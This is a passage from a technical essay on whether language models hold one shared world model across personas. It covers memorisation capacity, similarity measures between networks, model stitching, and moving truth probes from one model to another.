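The difference shows up in what the learner infers about one speaker from another. A geologist and a farmer are each asked whether a valley was once a lake, and each states the truth with probability 0.9. At the start the learner gives the lake a probability of 0.5. The geologist says that there was one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the lake rises to

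0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The farmer will now assert the lake if it existed and the farmer is right, or if it didn't and the farmer is wrong. The forecast is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A learner with separate stores files the geologist's statement under geologists, and its forecast for the farmer stays at 0.5.

Training rewards better forecasts because they lower a language model's loss, which is the average number of bits it would need to encode the text. A bit is the information in one fair coin toss. If both speakers report on the same valley, encoding the farmer's answer takes 1 bit with separate stores and about 0.68 bits with a common world. The common world's advantage fades once farmers have talked about the valley often enough to fill their own store. It is therefore largest for facts that only some kinds of speaker mention, which is why experiments on this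 question teach a model something new through one character and then ask another about it.

The forecast may not rise even when the characters share a world. If the farmer states the truth with probability r, the forecast is 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r). It falls to 0.18 if the farmer is wrong nine times out of ten, and stays at 0.5 if the farmer guesses at random. So an unchanged forecast is evidence of separate stores only if the model treats the other character as informed about the subject.

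A surprising statement can also change the learner's beliefs about the speaker instead of its beliefs about the world. Suppose that half of all speakers tell the truth with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The learner is 99% sure that the lake existed, and a new document denies it. The learner becomes 89% sure that the document comes from an unreliable speaker. Its confidence that the lake existed stays at 99%, because this mix of speakers would deny the lake equally often whether or not it existed.

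Language models do make inferences of this sort about speakers. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports an experiment in which the context contained nonsensical, innocuous questions with binary answers. The questions were the same for every persona, and only the answers differed, each carrying a single bit. The models picked up information about the persona from these answers and used it when answering questions about safety, which were unrelated in meaning to the earlier ones. The result supports the part of the formula that deals with p, but it doesn't test whether the personas share a w.

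Also, w does not have to be the truth. Only the errors that speakers make independently tend to cancel out, so if nearly everyone repeats the same myth, the learner predicts best by putting the myth in w. More generally, a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that any method that predicts an endless series of documents without regard to their order behaves as if the documents were independent given some common unknown. That unknown could be a list of facts about the Sun and the planets, or a survey of who says what about them. A model that had learned only the survey would have the plural picture from the last section and would still forecast every speaker well.

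### The cost of storing a fact more than once

Measurements of how much a language model can remember help quantify the argument that separate stores waste capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated this limit for factual knowledge. They trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers, and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must contain to recall them as accurately as it did. Models held about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number, such as a weight) after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

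Later measurements differ with the set-up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter for random strings of tokens, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the research as pointing to 2 to 4 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, came closest to repeating the original experiment. They used facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, so 2 bits is still a reasonable figure for facts.

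A model with a billion parameters can then hold 2 billion bits, or 40 million facts at 50 bits each if it stores each fact once. If it plays 100 personas and keeps a separate store for each, each persona has 400,000 facts. If the personas instead share a common store and each differs from it on 1% of the facts, their exceptions together take up as much room as the common store, which leaves space for 20 million shared facts. The table gives the number of facts available to each persona at three estimates of capacity.

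| Arrangement | 0.78 bits per parameter | 2 bits | 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, no exceptions | 15.6 million | 40 million | 72 million |
| 100 separate stores | 156,000 | 400,000 | 720,000 |
| One store, 1% exceptions for each persona | 7.8 million | 20 million | 36 million |

The choice of estimate changes the totals but not the ratios. With exceptions, a persona always has 50 times as many facts as it would have with its own store. (These figures ignore the cost of recording which facts each persona disputes. An efficient list would need about 8 extra bits per shared fact, which lowers 20 million to 18.5 million.)

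Separate stores would also learn more slowly. If a fact appears 1,000 times in the training text and the text is divided evenly among ten stores, each store is trained on it only 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much knowledge per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000.

A network is under pressure to share beliefs between personas only if memory is scarce. Memory is surely scarce for rare facts. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The pressure is much weaker for famous facts. Storing 10,000 of them separately for each of 100 personas takes 50 million bits, or 2.5% of the memory of the billion-parameter model, and the figure falls to 0.025% in a model a hundred times larger. So the extra capacity that should help large networks converge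 also gives them more room for duplicate stores. The facts that experimenters like to ask about, such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun, are famous ones that a network would have room to duplicate.

A network may also fail to save space when regularities in its data would allow it. Basareh and colleagues tested this with facts that imply one another. In one dataset every relation ran both ways, so if a was a sibling of b, b was also a sibling of a. Networks could memorise this dataset with fewer activations than random facts required, but only when the researchers tuned many of the training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, the regular data required as many activations as the random data. The networks were tiny, most with a single layer, and the datasets had fewer than 50,000 facts. Still, a hundred personas agreeing on a fact is also a regularity, and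 a network has to learn it before it can save any space.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that the source of a text affects what a network stores. When they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. When they put a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web page carries its domain name, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. The networks learned to favor the marked source without being told it was useful. A model might similarly store more of what reliable kinds of speakers say, whether it has one store of beliefs or several.

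### When training leaves duplicates

The calculations so far concern what a network would benefit from doing. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 position paper by Kumar, Clune and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that ordinary training leads a network to do it. They suspect that training to a fixed objective tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect one another.

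The researchers' main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred one of them over many generations by choosing images they liked. The researchers trained the other, which has the same architecture, from random weights in the usual way to reproduce the picture. The skull is nearly symmetric. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so one set of weights shapes both halves of the face. The trained network builds the halves separately, and its activations show no symmetry until the output layer. Changing single weights in the bred network opens the mouth or makes an eye wink, but in the trained network it only smears the picture.

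If facts fracture in the same way, a model might learn a medical fact once from textbooks and again from patients' forums, and never merge the two. Kumar and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen with arithmetic. Because a model encounters arithmetic and calculus at the same time in training, it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

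Their evidence from language models is more limited. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. That could mean that the larger model had merged its ways of counting, or only that it had more of them, and its answers don't show which. Kumar and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also allow that training on many skulls instead of one might have produced a unified design.

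The freedom that Braun and colleagues found in linear networks extends to nonlinear ones. They trained a network with a nonlinear hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it assigned to any training image. Their analysis covers which solutions exist but gives little information about which ones training reaches, so it isn't evidence that odd arrangements are likely. It does mean that a forecast of 0.82 for the farmer can't prove that a model has one store, because a network with two stores could produce the same forecast if its training usually wrote new facts into both.

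### What predictions can reveal about representations

For the last layer of a language model, predictions do constrain the representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a theorem about this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate it and test its limits. A language model turns the context x into a final vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for every token y, and sets P(y | x) in proportion to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

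log [ P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x) ] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models assign the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. Writing the equation for enough tokens gives linear equations that determine one model's f(x) from the other's. So f(x) = A f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every context. The proof requires the vectors to span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy when a model has tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions.

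The theorem supports a limited form of convergence between models. Two models that satisfy it can still have a low CKA score, because A can stretch some directions more than others. The theorem also requires identical predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical ones are not enough. They constructed pairs of models with rearranged vectors. As they made the token vectors longer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001 or below. This can happen because a confident model gives almost all the probability to one token. The tiny probabilities of the other tokens hardly affect the divergence, but they carry much of the information about how the model arranges its inputs.

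Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training. They trained image classifiers that had to represent each picture in just two dimensions. In one run, trucks ended up between cars and ships; in another, they were between cars and horses, although the two networks performed about equally well. On a simpler artificial task, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations, as the capacity argument suggests. Nielsen and colleagues note that nobody has a comparable theorem for the earlier layers.

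That gap matters for whether one model has a single world model. Two personas of one model use the same token vectors, so the same equations apply with A equal to the identity. The personas' final vectors are identical if and only if they assign the same probabilities to every possible next token. The final layer therefore reflects what the persona is about to write, whatever the model has stored. If the model also has a separate representation of what is true, it would have to be in an earlier layer.

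Another line of research makes more detailed predictions about what happens inside a network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from a simple machine with a few hidden states. To predict such a sequence as well as possible, a network has to track the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. It is an estimate about whatever is generating the text, so it differs from a world belief. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one machine the possible points form an intricate fractal. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced the fractal. In another case, the network separately represented belief states that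 gave the same forecast for the next token and differed only in their forecasts for later ones. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), later explained how a transformer approximates these calculations while processing earlier tokens in parallel.

This supports convergence for networks that learn from the same process, because the belief states depend on the process, not on the network. If two networks both encode the belief states linearly, that part of their representations must match up to a linear map.

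The world w stays the same from one document to the next, so a network can learn it gradually and keep it in its weights. The speaker p changes, so the network has to work out from the context who is writing. For personas, belief-state geometry therefore predicts that a language model's activations will carry a running estimate of the speaker, which fits the experiment with the nonsensical questions. But a network that kept a different astronomy for each kind of speaker, and used its estimate of p to choose between them, would fit the prediction equally well.

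## Similarity scores between models

The main evidence that separately trained networks converge comes from giving two networks the same items and checking whether both represent the same ones as similar. Huh and colleagues did this in 2024 with pictures and their captions, and found that similarities in image networks matched those in good language models more closely than those in poor ones. Studies from 2026 dispute how much of this match arises by chance, how detailed it is, and whether it covers the distances between items as well as which items are neighbours.

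### From paired inputs to a trend

An image network and a text-only language model can't take the same input, so comparing them requires paired inputs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran each picture through an image network and its caption through a language model, and recorded the activations at every layer. At each layer, the image networks have one vector that summarises the whole picture. A language model has a vector for each token, so the researchers averaged these over the caption. This gave them one vector per picture or caption at each layer.

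Next they found the k = 10 items closest to each item in each network. Let N_A(i) be the k items closest to item i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. With n items in total, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where the bars count the items that both sets contain. Suppose that three of the ten pictures closest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions that are also among the ten closest to the lighthouse's caption. That item scores 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is about 0.01.

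Huh and colleagues computed the overlap between every layer of an image network and every layer of a language model and kept the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers to compare. They plotted these scores for three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) against how well each language model predicted ordinary web text. The relationship was roughly linear, with better language models overlapping more with the image networks. The overlap was higher still for CLIP, an image network that learns from pictures and captions together, but it fell when CLIP was trained further to classify images.

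The team saw a similar pattern among 78 image networks, where those that did well on most of 19 test tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues applied the same method to astronomical images and spectra, and the overlap again generally rose with the models' capacity.

The trend is fairly clear, but the agreement between models is weak. The highest overlap between a language model and an image network was 0.16, so the two shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the overlap, so terse captions explain part of the gap. The results also depended on the method. The researchers found no strong alignment when they used only the vector for a caption's last token, and only a very weak trend when they used CKA,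 a score based on all pairwise similarities. They preferred to compare neighbours because CKA also depends on exactly how similar a network makes unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a sensible reason, but two networks can share neighbours without representing the world as a whole in the same way.

### Similarity by chance

Larger networks could get higher similarity scores without having more in common. According to EPFL, its researchers' work began with the question of why two random models that had not been trained on any data should score above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić trace the problem to the width and depth of large networks.

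CKA between two random networks rises with their width, the number of activations in a layer. Random vectors with many coordinates are almost at right angles to one another, so a wide layer of random activations represents each input as similar only to itself. Two such layers therefore have nearly the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which gives them a high CKA score. For two layers of width d containing independent noise, CKA on n inputs is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.09 at a width of 100, 0.49 at 1,000 and 0.80 at 4,000. Real activations vary along fewer directions than noise does, so their chance scores are usually lower. Chance neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each input.

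Depth tends to raise similarity scores because researchers compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 144. Bigger models usually have more layers and wider ones, so their raw CKA scores can rise with size even if their representations are unrelated.

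To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues use permutation calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, recompute the score for every pair of layers with the same shuffle, and take the maximum as before. If they repeat this 200 times, they have 200 scores that networks of exactly this size produce by chance. They add the real score, sort all 201 and take the 191st as a threshold τ, so that no more than 5% of the scores lie above it. The calibrated score is

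s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the real score. A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image network, using the 1,024 Wikipedia items from the original study. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks placed the same items near each other but not at similar distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, a weaker claim that they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

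A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and Gröger and colleagues present their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than a disproof. Shi and colleagues give a reason for that caution, which is that calibrating a maximum taken across layers can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, so a threshold set by shuffling the captions mostly reflects the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the two networks match.

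Suppose a small language model's best match with an image network scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.40. The calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.33. A larger model's best match scores 0.70, but a high chance level at another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.60. Its calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.25, which is lower than the small model's even though its best match is closer. If the chance level at the matching layers was still 0.40, calibrating those layers alone would have given (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.50.

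Shi and colleagues measured this in four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and maximum CKA with image networks. A correlation of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
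| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept the same direction in all four families. So the case against global convergence depends partly on taking a maximum. The case for it is also weak, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results come from three model sizes each, too few to rule out a coincidence.

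Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on a technical choice. Transformers produce a few extremely large activations, which Huh and colleagues cut down before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left them in, the trend in neighbour overlap halfway through the BLOOMZ models went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. Cutting down outliers is reasonable, since a handful of huge values can otherwise dominate every distance, but a trend that reverses without this step is less secure than a correlation of 0.85 suggests.

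### How detailed the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set. In such a small collection, the closest items to a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles, and two networks can agree on them because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more items. With millions available, two networks might both choose good neighbours that don't match. An image network might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

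With the original 1,024 items and k = 10, the overlap between the image network DINOv2 and one language model was 0.135. With 15 million items it was 0.008, and many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. The overlap stayed stable when they kept k at 1% of the items as the collection grew. With a million items, the trend for more capable language models to overlap more with image networks vanished at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000, which is also 1% of the items. The 2024 result therefore shows that better language models agree more with image networks about broad categories, but not that they agree more about fine detail.

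Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but interpret the fall differently. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large collection than in a small one, so the larger test measures finer distinctions, which accounts for at least part of the fall. In their test, enlarging the collection from 256 to 16,384 images reduced the median overlap between image and language networks from 0.091 to 0.0085. For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point, the overlap hardly changed. The fall is therefore not inevitable, and it is evidence against the claim that image and language networks are approaching the *same* representation, which would have to match at every scale. They could still share a coarse one.

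Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might lower the agreement between image and language networks. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated much longer descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. Longer descriptions raised agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between image and language networks was then only 51 to 58% of the agreement among image networks on a score that ranks all the distances between items, and 83 to 92% on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items.

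The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models had lower similarity scores than the trend among older models suggested. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. They didn't also improve the image networks, and a fixed image network could limit the score, although they saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

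In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that local versus global is the wrong contrast. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between the two scores could come from either feature. They therefore built a global score that ignores distances. For each network, they join all n items into a single tree using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, then count the links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this score also rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs of networks, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

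They then added distances to both scores. If two networks share a link but give it the lengths a and b, after rescaling, the link earns a credit of

exp(−|log(a/b)| / h),

where a smaller h is stricter. A 10% difference in length earns 0.91 when h is 1, 0.39 when h is 0.1 and almost nothing when h is 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%. Some loss is automatic, because any mismatch earns less credit under a stricter rule. The more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened. More capable networks agreed more about which items belong together, and this was much less true of how far apart the items are. The percentages suggest that the mismatches are often around 10%, so the distances are not wildly different for the neighbours that networks share.

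The claim about global structure is weaker. Shi and colleagues point out that a tree built from the shortest links always connects each item to its nearest neighbour. In the networks they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1, which explains much of the high correlation. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

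These disputes are partly about what "converge" should mean. Huh and colleagues use an idealised argument to predict that models will agree on all distances, which Shi and colleagues rank as the strongest standard of convergence. In their experiments, however, Huh and colleagues measured shared neighbours, one of the weaker standards. The four studies therefore contradict one another less than their titles suggest. The best-supported finding is that image and language networks share broad groupings of items, and that within the original range of models, more capable language models shared these groupings to a greater extent.

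### Comparing language models with one another

Language models agree with one another much more than they agree with image networks, and their agreement with one another is more relevant here because only language models play personas. Koepke and colleagues found overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 between networks of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, even with millions of items to choose from. Six language models from several families also ordered the descriptions within each ImageNet category in nearly the same way, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between their distances.

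But language models in such a test read the same text, which could itself make them look alike. Usama and Chang (2026) provide a control for this in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, just before it would begin to answer. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 possible pairs of 14 of the models.

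Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently. The drop appears in nearly every pair, though models with a low CKA may still agree on what is true, as the Moon-and-Paris models do.

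The models were also generally more similar on hard questions than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most 4 of the 14 models answered correctly, compared with 0.830 on questions that at least 10 answered correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906). These results make it harder to treat similarity as a sign that models are converging on the truth.

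However, Usama and Chang's control makes all these numbers harder to interpret. They also compared untrained models, whose weights were still random, and these scored higher than the trained models on both CKA (0.864 versus 0.612) and neighbour overlap (0.592 versus 0.435).

Width alone can't explain this, because unrelated networks would have a neighbour overlap of only about 0.01 on 800 questions. Usama and Chang attribute the result to the shared architecture of transformers. The questions probably contribute too. An untrained transformer roughly averages over the tokens so far, so questions with many words in common end up close together whatever the network's random weights.

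Permutation calibration wouldn't remove the similarity between untrained networks. Shuffling the questions breaks the match between two networks, so the threshold would be low and untrained networks would still pass it. Calibration tests whether two networks agree more than unrelated ones would. Comparing them with untrained networks is a closer test of the convergence hypothesis, because it shows whether they agree more than networks that have learned nothing.

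The early layers' score of 0.875 is poor evidence that training made the models alike, since untrained ones score 0.864. The scores for hard and easy questions lie on either side of that baseline, but Usama and Chang computed the baseline over all 800 questions together, so untrained networks might also represent the hard ones more similarly. The drop to 0.274 is more striking against this baseline, because it suggests that training makes the models' later layers less alike. Usama and Chang also report that CKA rises from zero at the first layer to 0.944 in the middle, and they see this as a sign that the similarity is learned. But at the first layer, the last token's vector depends only on that token, so if all the prompts ended with the same token, their vectors would be identical and centring would reduce them to zero.

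Comparison with untrained models is less likely to undermine the trend toward similarity between language and image networks. An untrained image network responds to colours and shapes and an untrained language model to shared words, so there is little reason to expect them to be similar on Wikipedia data. Even if untrained models scored higher than every trained one, the trend among trained models could still be real, because training could first make networks less similar and then more similar as they become more capable. The comparison would be much more important for the near-perfect similarity between language models on image descriptions.

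Usama and Chang also checked whether the models use the information they share. A probe that predicted one model's correct answers from its activations was right 66% of the time on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on the questions tested. A world belief has to affect what a model says or infers, so a similarity that the models hardly use would be weak evidence about what they believe.

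### The same statements under several personas

All these studies used captions, images or questions as inputs, and none varied the persona. They therefore recorded one vector per item at each layer of each network, in a single setting. Even perfect similarity scores between language models would not show whether the models switch beliefs as the two-astronomer models do.

With a simple change, the method could also help test the single world model hypothesis. A researcher could give models A and B the same list of statements twice, first with a prompt that sets up the ordinary assistant and then with one that sets up the medieval astronomer, and record activations only for the tokens of the statements. Comparing A with B under the same persona would still measure convergence, and the researcher could also compare A's activations under the two personas to measure how far those personas agree.

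The list would need some care, because the subject and wording of a statement usually affect its vector more than its truth does. One remedy is to use pairs of opposites, such as "The Sun orbits the Earth" and "The Earth orbits the Sun", and subtract each pair's average from both of its vectors. This removes what the two statements have in common, including their subject. If only a mark for truth were left, CKA between the personas would be

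(1 − 2f)²,

where f is the share of pairs on which the personas disagree. The score is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they disagree on half. When they disagree on everything it is 1 again, because reversing every mark leaves the similarities between statements unchanged. The personas should therefore dispute about half the pairs and agree on the rest.

Real activations would contain more than information about truth, so the researcher would also need reference points. Comparing two differently worded prompts for the same astronomer would show how much rewording alone lowers the score. Comparing the astronomer with a pirate who accepts modern astronomy would show the effect of style. The researcher should also choose in advance which layers to compare, since searching for the best match would favour the layers where the personas differ least.

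If the score fell for the astronomer but not for the pirate, that would be evidence that the persona affects how the model marks truth. The model might have a second set of beliefs, or it might have recorded the astronomer's opinion alongside its own. If the score didn't fall, and the activations did mark truth, the personas would probably share their content. Testing for a shared encoding would still require training a probe on one persona and applying it to the other, and testing for shared storage would require changing what the model has stored.

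## Transferring representations from one model to another

Transfer experiments directly test whether one network can use what another has computed. Researchers take activations, a probe or training data from one network, use them in another and measure how well they work. A similarity score doesn't show whether such transfer is possible, because it only compares how two networks arrange the same inputs.

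### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed it into a way of comparing representations. Bansal and colleagues took the early layers of one trained image classifier, B, and the late layers of another, A. They froze the weights of both and trained a simple layer to turn B's activations into input for A's late layers. The stitching penalty is the error rate of the joined network minus the error rate of A alone.

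The penalty was at most 3 percentage points when the two classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. It was at most 5 points when one network had learned from labelled photographs and the other from unlabelled ones, although CKA between such networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9. Unlike CKA, stitching is largely unaffected by differences that don't matter for the task, because the joining layer can learn to ignore them. To check that the joining layer wasn't solving the task by itself, Bansal and colleagues replaced B's early layers with untrained ones, and the penalty was high.

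A low penalty doesn't prove that the representations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small image network could feed a much earlier layer of another with little loss of accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer sometimes produces unusual activations that happen to lead to the right answers, instead of the activations that the receiving layers normally get.

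Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, reduced this risk by training the joining map to reproduce the other model's activations, without reference to the final output. They joined small and large language models of the same family. On web text, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium a loss of 2.77 (lower is better). Joining the small model's early layers to the medium model's late layers gave a loss of 3.08, so the better late layers did not improve the result. Joining the medium model's early layers to the small model's late layers gave 3.35. The smaller Gemma-2 model fitted the larger one less well. The loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Chen and colleagues joined the Gemma models at a later layer, which may explain part of the difference,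 since Usama and Chang found that later layers are less alike. The models in each pair also learned from the same data, so this is a fairly easy test of convergence.

A successful stitch shows that two networks carry much of the same information in forms that a simple map can translate. It can't show how either network stores that information. For example, stitching the model with duplicate stores for the assistant and the pirate to a model with a single store would work perfectly in both directions at any layer after the lookup, because the later layers would receive the same activations from either model.

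### Translating without paired examples

Stitching and similarity scores both require the two networks to process the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's using a million vectors from each model. The two sets of vectors come from different texts, so the training data never includes both models' vectors for the same text.

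The translator has an input adapter for each model, a shared network in the middle and an output adapter for each model. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't tell apart from real ones. The translator could still turn the vector for a text about tax into a realistic vector for a text about football, so Jha and colleagues add two main constraints. Translating a vector to the other model's space and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the inner products between the vectors of different texts. When the researchers removed either constraint for one pair of models, the share of texts that the translator matched correctly fell from 91% to zero.

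The method works only if the two clouds of vectors have nearly the same shape and that shape is irregular. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well. To test the method, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a new text and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same text. For pairs of models built on different base networks, the closest vector was the correct one in 82 to 100% of cases. Pairs built on the same base network are less informative because their vectors often matched without any translation.

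This is stronger evidence of convergence than the weak overlap between image networks and language models. But Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same kind of input and training objective, and accuracy was lower on data less like the training data. On medical records, it was between 1 and 60% for models with different bases. For CLIP, which learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction of translation. The researchers also trained from several random starting points and kept the best result, so the figures are better evidence that a good translation exists than that a single run will find it.

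Embedding models have no personas, so their success at this test is evidence only for convergence between models.

### Moving truth probes between models

Translation between language models is more relevant, because it can transfer information about truth. A truth probe scores an activation vector h by an inner product, w·h. A researcher can use model A's probe on model B by translating B's activations into A's space with a matrix M. Since w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h, the vector Mᵀw works as a probe for B, without anyone labeling statements for B.

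Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, mapped representations between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text without truth labels. They then used the maps to transfer probes for truth, trained on answers to questions about popular misconceptions, and probes for positive sentiment, trained on reviews. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Each model's own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, and the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the advantage over guessing. At those rates, a score of 0.97 would fall to between 0.88 and 0.93.

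Transfer can succeed even when a similarity score is tiny, as the Moon-and-Paris models show. The best linear map between them preserves the truth mark exactly and drops the information about subject and wording, so one model's truth probe would work perfectly on the other. The two-astronomer models would also pass this test, although each has two sets of beliefs.

Sadeghi and Becker's second test is more relevant to beliefs, because it involves the model's output as well as its activations. They took a truth direction from one model and added it to another's activations, a technique called steering, then measured how much this favoured true answers over false ones. They did the same for sentiment. The transferred directions had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own, and in 11 of 12 comparisons steering lost more of its effect in the transfer than probing did. Nine of the 12 were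 inconclusive by thresholds they had set in advance. Still, the models seem to share both the signal that a probe reads and some of the machinery that uses information about truth, which is more than Usama and Chang found with their transferred probe for correct answers.

These models learned from overlapping text, which might explain the agreement. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a test with less overlap, using models each trained on a single language. The researchers rotated activations from an English model into the space of a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model, then replaced that model's own activations with them. This moved the answer towards the English model's concept in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% when the replacement activations came from the same model.

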